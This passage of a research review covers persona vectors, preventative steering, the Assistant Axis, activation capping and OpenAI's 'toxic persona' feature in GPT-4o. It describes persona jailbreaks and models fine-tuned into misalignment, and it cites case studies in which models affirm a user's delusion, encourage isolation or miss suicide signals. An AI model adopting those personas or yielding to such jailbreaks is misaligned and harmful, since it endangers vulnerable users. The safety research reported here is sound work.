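L is the loss and c is the strength of the added vector. When the sum is negative, adding more of the vector would lower the loss, so training pushes the weights towards the trait. The sum is zero at the strength that minimizes the loss. Above that strength, the vector adds more evil than the answers contain, so training pushes the weights away from the trait. Much of the protection at high strengths therefore seems to come from weight changes that counteract the vector.

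To test whether the push matters, Grant and colleagues altered the gradient directly instead of adding the vector. They changed only the gradient's component along the evil direction. Forcing this component to point away from evil cut the evil score after one epoch (one pass through the data) from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it to point towards evil made a model trained on ordinary data score 97.7, although this kind of forcing also badly damaged coherence. Deleting the component barely helped, leaving the score at 89.6, and deleting it during preventative steering weakened the protection but did not eliminate it. The reversed push therefore accounts for some of the protection, but something else also contributes.

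A result similar to the table's top row also appeared in a real model. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering it away from a misaligned persona, which is the wrong sign for preventing misalignment. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50% in each of three training runs, while steering with random vectors left the rate at or below its starting point.

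### Teaching a model 1,000 new facts

In September 2025 Chen and Arditi tried preventative steering on a more everyday problem. A company may want to teach a model about events that happened after its training data ended. True statements about these events are as unfamiliar to the model as invented ones, so training on new facts may also teach it to assert things it has no basis for.

The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 facts from after December 2023 and rephrase each as 20 short question-and-answer conversations, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on those conversations. They tested each fact with a newly worded question, used a judge to score hallucination on separate questions, and checked general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They applied the hallucination vector at all layers for both kinds of steering and tried a range of strengths.

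| Model | Correct on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 93% |
| Plain fine-tuning, vector subtracted at answer time (strength 2.0) | 37% |
| Vector added during fine-tuning (strength 1.25) | 79% |

To make the comparison fair, the last two rows use the steering strengths that returned hallucination to its original score of about 20 out of 100. Answer-time steering also lowered MMLU accuracy substantially, while preventative steering largely preserved it.

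Chen and Arditi call the side effects of preventative steering minor, but the drop from 93% to 79% means the model got about 140 fewer of the 1,000 facts right, and the training was meant to teach those facts. The accuracy figures also don't separate wrong answers from refusals to guess. A model steered away from hallucination may withhold a fact it has learned, which could explain part of the fall to 37%.

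They then tried the method on two datasets that teach no bad trait, one of sound medical answers and one of answers the model had generated itself. Ordinary fine-tuning on either set did not make the model more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate. With preventative steering, evil stayed at zero, and sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual levels to about zero. MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

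The self-generated set is more informative because the model can learn almost nothing from its own answers except how to cancel the added vector. The traits still dropped, as the toy example predicts when the data don't reward rudeness. Chen and Arditi took this as a sign that the method is unlikely to do harm on clean data. MMLU is a narrow check for harm, since it would not show, for example, whether the model had become reluctant to answer ordinary questions.

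Grant and colleagues directly tested how much useful learning the vector blocks. They wrote the evil training answers entirely in capital letters, so that a selective method would teach the model to use capitals but not to be evil. Adding the evil vector at strength 2 cut the evil score from 91.9 to 37.5, but also cut the share of capitals from 99.4% to 50.8%. Strengths of 3 and above kept out nearly all the evil, but also most of the capitals.

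### Side effects on refusals

Tang and colleagues looked for side effects that MMLU would miss. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers while adding the matching vector at one layer, at strengths from 0 to 3. They then used three benchmarks to measure how readily each model helped with harmful requests. HarmBench measures the share of attacks that succeed, StrongREJECT scores harmful replies against a rubric, and XSTest includes unsafe requests that a model should refuse.

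| Vector | Model | HarmBench attack success, strength 0 | Strength 3 | Trait still shown at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

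The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the fall in attack success came at strengths up to 1.25, where all three models still hallucinated more than 96% of the time. Coherence held steady and MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points in any series, so the usual checks would not have detected the change in refusals.

The change was mostly an improvement, perhaps because steering undid most of the damage from the hallucination data. Before any steering, HarmBench attacks succeeded far more often against models trained on that data than against the same models trained on sycophancy data (61% compared with 8% for Llama). A vector separating made-up answers from admissions of ignorance may also capture a general willingness to answer, which could explain the effect, though Tang and colleagues did not test this.

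On the two Qwen models, success on the other two benchmarks fell close to zero, but compliance with XSTest's unsafe requests levelled off at 25–30% in the smaller model and 37–43% in the larger. Tang and colleagues did not run the benchmarks on the original models, so it is unclear whether steering restored the original level of refusal or exceeded it. They also report no results on harmless requests, which matter because a model that refused nearly everything would also score well on HarmBench.

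The benchmarks gave conflicting results for the sycophancy vector. In Llama, HarmBench attack success rose while XSTest compliance fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the StrongREJECT score fell from 17% to 5%, but XSTest compliance rose slightly. In Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench attack success ended at its starting level and XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have concluded that steering made the model safer, less safe or no different.

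Each point in the audit comes from a single training run and has no confidence interval, so the rise from 8.2% to 11.9% in Llama could easily be noise. The drops of 39 to 85 points in three models are much less likely to be noise, although the exact shape of the curves is uncertain. Tang and colleagues chose the layers for the 14-billion-parameter model by scaling up those used in the smaller Qwen model, which may have made steering less effective.

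Grant and colleagues independently found a weak effect on hallucination itself. Their preventative steering lowered it only from 99.3 to 86.0 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 99.2 to 98.5 in Qwen3-4B. Both groups steered at one layer and trained on answers full of fabrications. Chen and Arditi steered at every layer and trained on facts meant to be true, which is probably an easier case. Their success doesn't show that the method can protect a model from data that trains it to make things up.

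### Removing the direction instead

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, also intervenes on activations during training and stops afterwards. It deletes the unwanted direction where preventative steering adds to it. For a single direction the formula is

h − ((h · v) / |v|²) v

which leaves the activation with a score of exactly zero along v. The researchers find the directions by comparing activations before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run, then reading the text on which each candidate is most active to decide which ones represent the unwanted concept. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method cut emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

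A score of zero doesn't necessarily mean the trait is absent. In the toy example, ordinary answers score −1, so deleting the direction raises them to 0, a fifth of the way to the score for rude answers. Chen and colleagues suspected that concept ablation sometimes worked because it raised scores in this way, making it an unintended form of preventative steering.

Casademunt responded by testing the method's two effects separately. Deleting a direction changes the activations and blocks the training signal that would flow back through that direction. A variant that changed the activations but let the signal through worked almost as well as the full method in one of the two models and not at all in the other. In that second model, blocking only the signal gave most of the full method's benefit.

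A further test by Casademunt fits the suspicion. Adding a constant vector during training worked in both models, but in the model where changing the activations had been enough, the vector had to point the same way as the shift caused by ablation, and in the other it had to point the opposite way. So ablation may push towards misalignment in one model and away from it in the other. Casademunt did not check this by steering the finished models, and could not fully explain why blocking the signal helped in only one of them.

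In a later experiment, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* removed a group of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. Removing the persona directions only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, eliminated about a third of the misalignment. However, the model trained without those directions also failed to learn the bad advice, so the result is weak evidence that deletion can remove a trait and leave other learning intact. Removing the directions from the weight updates instead of the activations had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%).

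In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on nine tasks designed to test selectivity, each with training data that taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. In one task, the data was reckless advice about extreme sports translated into French, and the model was supposed to learn to use French without becoming misaligned. On average, preventative steering gave a better trade-off between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one than concept ablation did. It was roughly level with inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts and removes it afterwards. The confidence intervals were wide, and the ranking varied from task to task.

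Preventative steering did better than prompting on traits that a prompt could not reliably bring out, working in two cases out of three. Riché and colleagues' method worked in all three. It trains a removable set of weights to produce the unwanted trait, freezes them during fine-tuning and then discards them, much as Zhou and colleagues did in 2023. The basic version of this method suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than preventative steering but preserved less of the wanted ones.

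It is uncertain how long this protection lasts as training continues. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) blocked selected sparse-autoencoder features during fine-tuning, which suppressed emergent misalignment for one epoch. When training continued under the same constraint, the misalignment returned, apparently through directions at the same layer that the selected features did not cover. Preventative steering does not block the trait's direction, so it may not fail in the same way, but Riché and colleagues trained for only one epoch and Grant and colleagues for three.

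## The Assistant Axis and drift from a model's default character

The vectors discussed so far each represent a single trait. *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), by Christina Lu, Jack Gallagher, Jonathan Michala, Kyle Fish and Jack Lindsey, studies whole characters. It locates a model's default assistant among the other characters the model can play, and tests whether ordinary conversations move the model away from that default.

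"The Assistant Axis" studied three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. None of these models was at the frontier, and the researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so the results may not carry over to the assistants most people use. Three of the paper's five authors work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

### From 275 roles to a map of characters

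With help from Claude Sonnet 4, Lu and colleagues listed 275 human and nonhuman roles, such as gamer, consultant, oracle and hive. Claude wrote five system prompts for each role. The model being studied then answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. The questions covered topics on which characters would differ, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. For comparison, the model also answered all 240 questions as itself, under each of four neutral system prompts (such as "Respond as yourself") and once with no system prompt.

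A judge sorted the answers into three groups: those that fully played the role, those that showed some of the role but in which the model still called itself an AI, and those that did not take on the role. A role vector is the average activation at the model's middle layer over all the tokens of the answers in one of the first two groups. One role could therefore have two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot", if each group had at least ten answers. This left between 377 and 463 vectors per model. Unlike a persona vector, a role vector needs no opposite prompt, because the researcher subtracts nothing at this stage.

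The result is a few hundred points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which these points are most spread out. It first subtracts the average of the points from each one, so that they centre on zero. The first component is the direction with the greatest variance, the second is the direction with the greatest variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on.

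Suppose activations had only two entries and, after centring, were (4, 1) for a reviewer, (4, −1) for a tutor, (−4, 1) for a bard and (−4, −1) for a ghost. The squared values add up to 64 for the first entry and 4 for the second, so the first principal component runs along the first entry and explains 64/68 of the variance, or 94%. The calculation doesn't use the role names, so researchers interpret a component by looking at which roles lie at each end.

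In the real models, explaining 70% of the variance among roles took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Lu and colleagues call this small set of dimensions persona space. Its components accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across 18,777 answers to ordinary chat messages. Much of the rest probably reflects the answers' topics and sentence structure.

### Why the first component looks like distance from the assistant

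The first component runs from characters such as the bohemian, trickster, bard and ghost to the evaluator, reviewer, analyst and consultant. This ordering is very similar in all three models, with a correlation above 0.92 between every pair. Later components differ more between models. The second, for example, runs from collective beings (swarm, hive) to individuals (teenager, procrastinator) in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic roles in Gemma.

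The best evidence about what the first component means comes from the model's answers when it isn't playing a role. The researchers projected the average activation from these answers onto the top ten components and measured its distance from the nearer end of each, with the full range of roles scaled to 1. The default assistant was close to the end of the range only on the first component, where the distance was 0.03. On the other nine it was between 0.27 and 0.50.

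This pattern depends on which roles are on the list. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) describes a similar analysis of social roles sorted into five levels, from micro to macro. The first principal component followed those levels, explaining 53% of the variance in a Qwen model and 42% in a Llama model, and the default assistant lay near level three in one and level four in the other. PCA finds the direction of greatest variation within a given list, and the list of 275 roles includes office workers, ghosts and leviathans. Those roles differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant, but that may not be the main difference among characters in general.

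### Defining the axis

Lu and colleagues next computed a direction that has the assistant at one end by construction:

Assistant Axis = average default activation − average of the fully role-playing vectors

The Assistant Axis is the difference between the model's mean activation as its default character and its mean activation across played roles, computed separately at each layer. A high projection onto the axis means the model is close to its default, and a low one means it is closer to the average played role. At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first principal component in all three models.

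The paper recommends the axis over the first component because PCA does not guarantee that its first component will concern the assistant. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of the three models, the default character did not lie at either end of the first component. The first component also reduced harmful answers less than the axis did in the capping experiments described below, although it worked about as well for steering and tracking conversations.

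Other groups have rebuilt the axis with much less data. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt it in Qwen 3 32B with only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about as close as two of their own runs were to each other (0.969). They also extracted a persona vector for "assistant" as a trait, using five roles from the far end of the axis as the opposite. That vector had a similarity of 0.831 with the published axis. *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes a comparable direction built from 40 neutral prompts that either an assistant or a persona such as a talking dog could plausibly answer. An outside researcher who can read a model's activations can therefore obtain roughly this direction with little data.

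The axis is also distinct from the direction that governs refusals. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that the two are nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities of −0.118 in a Llama model and −0.060 in a Qwen model.

### Steering away from the assistant and towards it

To test what the axis does, Lu and colleagues added multiples of it to the model's activations at a middle layer, at every token. To test steering away from the assistant, they gave the model one of 50 roles that already resemble the assistant, such as researcher, lawyer or debugger, and asked questions like "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?" Without steering, models usually accept such a role but still describe themselves as an AI.

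Steering Qwen, Gemma and Llama modestly away from the assistant end of the axis made all three more likely to lose their assistant identity. Without steering, Qwen gave its own name and its developer's when it was told to be a debugger and asked its name. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. Qwen tended to invent human biographies, Gemma tended to invent nonhuman names, and Llama did both about equally.

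Stronger steering produced mystical, theatrical prose. Gemma, cast as a judge, described itself as a gavel and a scale of justice. This style might be how the average non-assistant character sounds, or it might partly result from strong steering disrupting the model. Steering with random vectors of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

The researchers tested steering towards the assistant on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. These jailbreaks told the model to play a character who would willingly help with something harmful. Across 1,100 combinations of character and question, the unsteered models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without the character.

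Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced harmful answers. Outright refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, which fits the finding that the axis and the refusal direction are nearly unrelated. More often, the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. When Llama was cast as an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses, it suggested boycotts instead of sabotage. Some answers seem to have misunderstood the question. When a jailbreak cast Qwen as the head of a trafficking ring and asked how it chose its targets, the steered model gave bland advice about recruiting job candidates. Such answers count as harmless, though a developer would hardly want an assistant to give them.

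Yoo and colleagues found the same effect with a different jailbreak and a different judge. They asked Qwen 3 32B to play an amoral chatbot and sent it harmful requests in nine languages other than English. Steering towards the assistant cut the rate of clearly useful help with these requests from 51.1% to 22.9%, while steering away raised it only to 57.7%. Lu and colleagues also found that steering away raised the harmful rate only slightly. The jailbreak has presumably already moved the model most of the way in that direction, so steering it further adds little.

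### The same direction before assistant training

A base model has gone through pretraining but has not yet been trained to be an assistant. To find out what the axis means at that stage, Lu and colleagues added the axis from the finished versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to the base versions. They had the models complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times for each combination of opening and steering strength.

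Adding the axis made the speakers in these completions more often therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often people with a spiritual or religious purpose. They also described themselves as friendlier and kinder. In Gemma they became less outgoing and less anxious, and in Llama they became less creative and less curious. The researchers conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that associations such as being an AI form later.

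This agrees with the early trait vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found in OLMo. It also fits the view in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and that later training draws out and refines one of them.

In a second comparison, Lu and colleagues computed role vectors in base Gemma from answers that the finished model had written. Each vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the finished model's vector for the same role. The two models therefore represent the same text in nearly the same way, but this doesn't show that the base model would play the roles similarly if it wrote the answers itself.

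### Which conversations cause drift

A jailbreak changes a model's character on purpose. Lu and colleagues use the term persona drift for cases where the model moves away from its default character during a conversation without being instructed to. They tested for it by simulating four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks, and philosophical discussions about AI. For each kind, they wrote five imaginary users and had a language model supply 20 topics per user, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Another language model played the user, and the researchers repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in that role. They then projected the average activation of each reply from the tested model onto the axis.

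Coding conversations stayed close to the default throughout. Writing conversations mostly did too, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users asked for a particular creative voice. All three models moved well towards the role-playing end in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user. Llama drifted most in philosophical discussions.

The researchers then tested how well the user's latest message predicted the model's position on the Assistant Axis. They converted 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and fitted a regression to predict the next reply's position from those numbers. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

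Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the model near its default. Low projections followed messages in which the user pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded descriptions of its experience, asked for a specific authorial voice or disclosed emotional distress.

These figures fit a model whose position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message, although the word "drift" suggests gradual movement. If position depends on the latest message, and neighbouring messages resemble one another, then the change from one reply to the next will be small and hard to predict. One of the jailbreak conversations also fits this explanation. Qwen, told to play a broker of insider information, returned to its normal range after a series of ordinary how-to questions, and then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the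 repeated runs.

The regression can't rule out an effect of the earlier conversation, though, because each message also depends on what came before it. Sending the same message after different histories is a better test. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ContextEcho*, using real coding sessions donated by developers. They copied a session up to some point, told the model to set the task aside, and asked a short question, such as what its favourite programming language was. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

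After the real session, 17 of 23 models sounded less like a standard assistant than they did after the filler, scoring at least 0.30 points lower on a scale from 0 to 3. One model named Python as a preference after the session, though it had said after the filler that it had no preferences. The shift was often present at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily as the session got longer.

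This does not necessarily contradict the stable coding conversations in *The Assistant Axis*, because the two studies measured different things. Ding and colleagues scored replies to personal questions asked after coding, while *The Assistant Axis* tracked activations during coding. A model could stay near its default while fixing a bug and still answer a personal question less guardedly afterwards. The comparison across 23 models also used only one session, and text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the effect does not seem to depend on a particular history.

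Ding and colleagues also tried to reverse the shift with a short reminder of the model's identity and an example of the expected style of answer, which can be given through a chat interface. This restored the assistant-like tone in nearly all the models they tested, but their placebo controls suggest that other short interruptions may have a similar effect.

### What position on the axis says about harm

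To test whether moving away from the default is linked to harmful behaviour, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions, giving 2,750 opening exchanges at many positions on the axis. They followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, one at a time, and recorded how often the model gave a harmful answer.

The further an opening lay from the assistant, the more harmful answers tended to follow, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. Squaring those figures, position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harm between openings. Some of the rest obviously comes from the role itself, since an angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant but the demon gives more harmful answers.

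Openings near the assistant end of the axis very rarely led to harmful answers, while openings far from it led to answers that ranged from kind to cruel. A monitor could therefore take a high projection as a sign that a harmful answer is unlikely, at least for these models and questions, and a low one as a reason to look more closely.

The openings also got their positions from assigned roles, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model that has drifted during a talk about someone's grief becomes equally willing to help with a crime. The evidence for harm after unprompted drift is a handful of case studies. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was awakening and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality. In others, Qwen encouraged a distressed user to withdraw from other people, and Llama failed to recognise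 that a user was talking about suicide.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues devised activation capping, which, unlike steering, changes only the activations that have moved too far from the assistant. The formula follows from one property of projections. Let v be the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and write ⟨h, v⟩ for the projection of the activation h onto it. Adding k times v to the activation raises its projection by exactly k:

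⟨h + k·v, v⟩ = ⟨h, v⟩ + k·⟨v, v⟩ = ⟨h, v⟩ + k,

because ⟨v, v⟩ = 1. Suppose the projection should never fall below a floor τ. If it is already at τ or above, k should be 0. If it is lower, k should be the shortfall, τ − ⟨h, v⟩. Both cases fit into a single expression, k = −min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0), which gives the published rule:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Take v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length one, and h = (2, 4, 1). The projection is 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2. With a floor of 5, the minimum of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, so the rule adds 3v:

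(2, 4, 1) + (1.8, 0, 2.4) = (3.8, 4, 3.4).

The new projection is 2.28 + 2.72 = 5, exactly the floor. The table compares this with ordinary steering that adds 3v every time.

| Projection before | After capping with a floor of 5 | After adding 3v |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 10 |

Although the method is called capping, here it sets a minimum. Replacing "min" with "max" in the formula would set a maximum, which could be useful for limiting an unwanted trait. Capping requires write access to the activations for as long as the model is in use.

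Capping one layer had little useful effect, so the researchers capped several neighbouring layers at once, at every token. Capping worked best at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. The researchers report no capping results for Gemma.

To choose the floor, the researchers collected projections from 912,000 answers, a mixture of default and role-played ones, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability, and it lies close to the default assistant's average. They seem to count percentiles down from the assistant end of the range, since they describe the 1st as stricter than the 25th. That would explain how the 25th can be near the average of a character at one end of the range. If the projections of ordinary replies spread evenly around that average, a floor near it will alter close to half of them,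 not only the extreme departures.

With these settings, harmful answers to the 1,100 jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Performance held up on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. The reduction is relative, so a 60% cut from the rates of 65% to 88% given earlier would leave roughly 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks still working.

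The researchers also replayed the case studies with capping, using the same user messages. Qwen now hedged about its own awareness and encouraged the user towards healthier behaviour, and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress. A real user would have reacted to these different replies, so the replays show how capping changes individual answers but not how the whole conversation would have gone.

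### How far to trust these results

The simulated users probably make drift look more common than it is. The model playing the user was instructed that its purpose was "evoking interesting persona behavior" in its conversation partner. It also had to keep the conversation going when a topic ran out, where a person might have stopped. People did check that the transcripts seemed natural. The contrast between coding and therapy conversations should still hold, since all the simulated users had the same instructions. The size of the drift is less certain, and Lu and colleagues call for a study with human users.

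*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines real conversations like those in the case studies, taken from the logs of 19 people. All 19 received messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its sentience or abilities, and 15 expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. The study selected people who had been affected, so it cannot show how common the problem is. The logs also contain no activations, so researchers cannot tell from them whether the chatbots had moved along anything like the Assistant Axis.

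The 60% figure is probably somewhat optimistic. Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layer position, number of layers and floor, and reported the best one. They describe no separate set of jailbreaks held back for a final test, so some of the best setting's advantage, including its small gains on the benchmarks, may be luck with these particular prompts. They did check the setting on case studies, but only a few. The steering results from Yoo and colleagues make it more credible that the direction itself reduces harm, though they did not test the cap on jailbreaks.

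Four benchmarks can also miss many side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that, in three models, steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested. Much of this came from answers becoming generally more elaborate or more terse, which a multiple-choice exam would not detect. Capping changes fewer activations than steering does, so it may have fewer side effects, but researchers would have to test for them.

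Capping has a more definite problem with languages other than English. Yoo and colleagues computed a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Two Swahili runs agreed with each other at 0.886, so noise explains little of that gap. They then compared the model's default state in each language with the published English floor, and only English was above it. In the other 30 languages, capping would alter the average default state even if the user had asked for nothing unusual, with the largest changes in languages that have little text on the web.

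They did not measure how this would affect the answers, and no native speakers checked their machine translations. The English axis also steered the model in other languages almost as well as each language's own axis did. When steering away from the assistant, the rates of harmful help differed by about two percentage points. The direction therefore seems to transfer across languages better than the floor does, and a developer using capping would at least need to set the floor separately for each language.

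### Whether the default is the right place to stay

Capping keeps a model close to the character its developer trained, including its faults. If the default assistant flatters users, capping preserves the flattery. Lu and colleagues accept this limitation. They treat building a good character and keeping the model in it as separate tasks, and capping addresses only the second. Other researchers have since tried steering with role vectors to reduce sycophancy.

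The default may not be a single, well-defined character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) relays an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that developers never fully specified the assistant, and that models fill the gaps with patterns from pretraining and from inconsistent examples of how assistants behave. On this view, averaging the default answers gives a usable reference point, but closeness to it is weak evidence of how the model will act in situations its training never covered.

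Users sometimes want the model to depart from its default character. A novelist might ask for a rough, ironic narrator, and such requests were among those that lowered the projection, but none of the four benchmarks tests creative writing. Someone in distress may need more warmth than a consultant would offer. The emotional intelligence scores suggest that capping leaves the relevant skills intact, but Lu and colleagues do not claim that the capped replies were the best way to answer a person at risk.

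A developer can also try to stabilise the character through training, which requires no intervention while the model runs. The AI company Reflection did this with its Beam model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company holds that the model's identity as an AI assistant should never change, because researchers have found that departures from it predict misaligned behaviour. Reflection trained Beam with reinforcement learning on ordinary questions about the model's identity and on deliberate attempts to alter that identity. A model trained this way might still drift in a long conversation about a user's grief even if it answers "Who are you?" correctly, so developers would need to test for that separately.

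## Persona features that OpenAI found in GPT-4o

A researcher has to name a trait or character before computing a persona vector or a role vector for it. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI instead looked for changes inside the model first and interpreted them afterwards. They used a sparse autoencoder to find which of 2.1 million features had become more active in copies of GPT-4o that fine-tuning had made broadly malicious. Several of the features that mattered most seemed to represent characters, including one they named the "toxic persona".

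GPT-4o is a closed model, so the study depended on internal access at OpenAI. The team trained the autoencoder on activations from the base model and on text from its pretraining data, neither of which OpenAI releases. OpenAI did publish the study's fine-tuning datasets, test prompts and graders, which other groups can use on open-weight models. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

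### The models under comparison

GPT-4o wrote the training data. It produced 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas (health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science), and three answers to each question: one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. One question was about nosebleeds after using a sauna. The obviously wrong answer recommended more time in the sauna so the body could get used to it. The subtly wrong answer recommended taking aspirin beforehand to thin the blood, which sounds informed but would make the bleeding worse. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, and further copies on secure and insecure code.

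The researchers tested each copy on 44 open-ended prompts, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. A grader rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how evil it was, and the misalignment score is the percentage rated 4 or 5. To keep refusals and garbled, off-topic or absurd answers from inflating the score, the researchers replaced them with fresh samples. A wish for more power did not count unless it came with harmful intent.

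Copies trained on wrong answers about health, cars, mathematics or science scored between 56% and 71%. The copy trained on insecure code scored about 20%, and copies trained on correct answers scored zero.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

The autoencoder represents each residual-stream activation at GPT-4o's middle layer with 64 active features. Wang and colleagues trained it on 136 billion tokens, then applied it unchanged to the original chat model and to every fine-tuned copy. Each feature is therefore the same direction in every model, so its values can be compared across models. This comparison assumes that fine-tuning leaves most of the model's representations unchanged, which is reasonable after a short training run.

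Comparing a model's internals before and after fine-tuning is known as model diffing. Here it had five steps.

1. Run the original model and a misaligned copy on the 44 prompts. For each feature, average its value over all tokens except those of the system prompt.
2. Subtract the original model's average from the copy's. The researchers averaged this difference over nine misaligned copies, then ranked the features by how much they had risen. Feature #10 had the tenth-largest rise. Keep the top 1,000.
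3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 in turn, adding the feature's direction at every token with a length 0.4 times that of a typical activation. Keep the 40 that produce the most misalignment.
4. For each of the 40, try strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and choose the highest that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Keep the ten features that produce the most misalignment at their chosen strengths.
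5. Read the texts on which each of the ten is most active, and give it a name.

The steering steps are needed because a feature can rise without causing harm, for instance if it tracks a change in formatting. None of the nine features that rose more than #10 reached the final ten, but #573 did.

| Feature | Text on which it is most active | Misalignment score when added to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| #10, toxic persona | Speech by morally questionable characters | 57% |
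| #89, sarcastic advice | Long passages of sarcastic bad advice | 43% |
| #31, sarcasm and satire | Sarcasm in reported speech | 38% |
| #55, sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | 23% |
| #340, "what not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense | 15% |
| #274, conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from many franchises | 9% |
| #401, miscellaneous fiction | Narration in mixed genres | 8% |
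| #249, understatement | Fiction that plays down what is happening | 7% |
| #269, scathing review | Snarky, negative reviews | 6% |
| #573, first-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue | 6% |

The steering effect falls off quickly across the features, and the last few barely steer the model. Most of the evidence about misaligned characters concerns the first four.

### How the researchers inferred what the features mean

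Wang and colleagues used several kinds of evidence to interpret #10. The web pages that activate it most usually contain quotations from unpleasant people. OpenAI's summary of the work includes some examples, such as a transcript of German wartime airmen joking about firing on a crowd and a fan-fiction passage in which a character plots to trick Harry Potter into marriage. In a public collection of chatbot conversations, the feature was most active on jailbreaks and on passages that users had flagged as offensive.

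The researchers also compared the feature's direction with the directions the model uses to produce each word in its vocabulary. The closest words included "killing", "attackers" and "executions", along with some that make little sense, such as "allot". When they steered GPT-4o with the feature, it answered like a comically evil character.

The evidence above would also fit a feature for nasty language in general. To test whether #10 has more to do with characters, the researchers gathered 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions, and had a model pick out the jailbreaks that describe a rule-breaking persona in detail. A randomly chosen persona jailbreak activated #10 more strongly than a randomly chosen ordinary instruction 96% of the time, and more strongly than a randomly chosen jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time. This is the best evidence for calling #10 a "persona"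 feature, although persona jailbreaks may also use cruder language than other jailbreaks.

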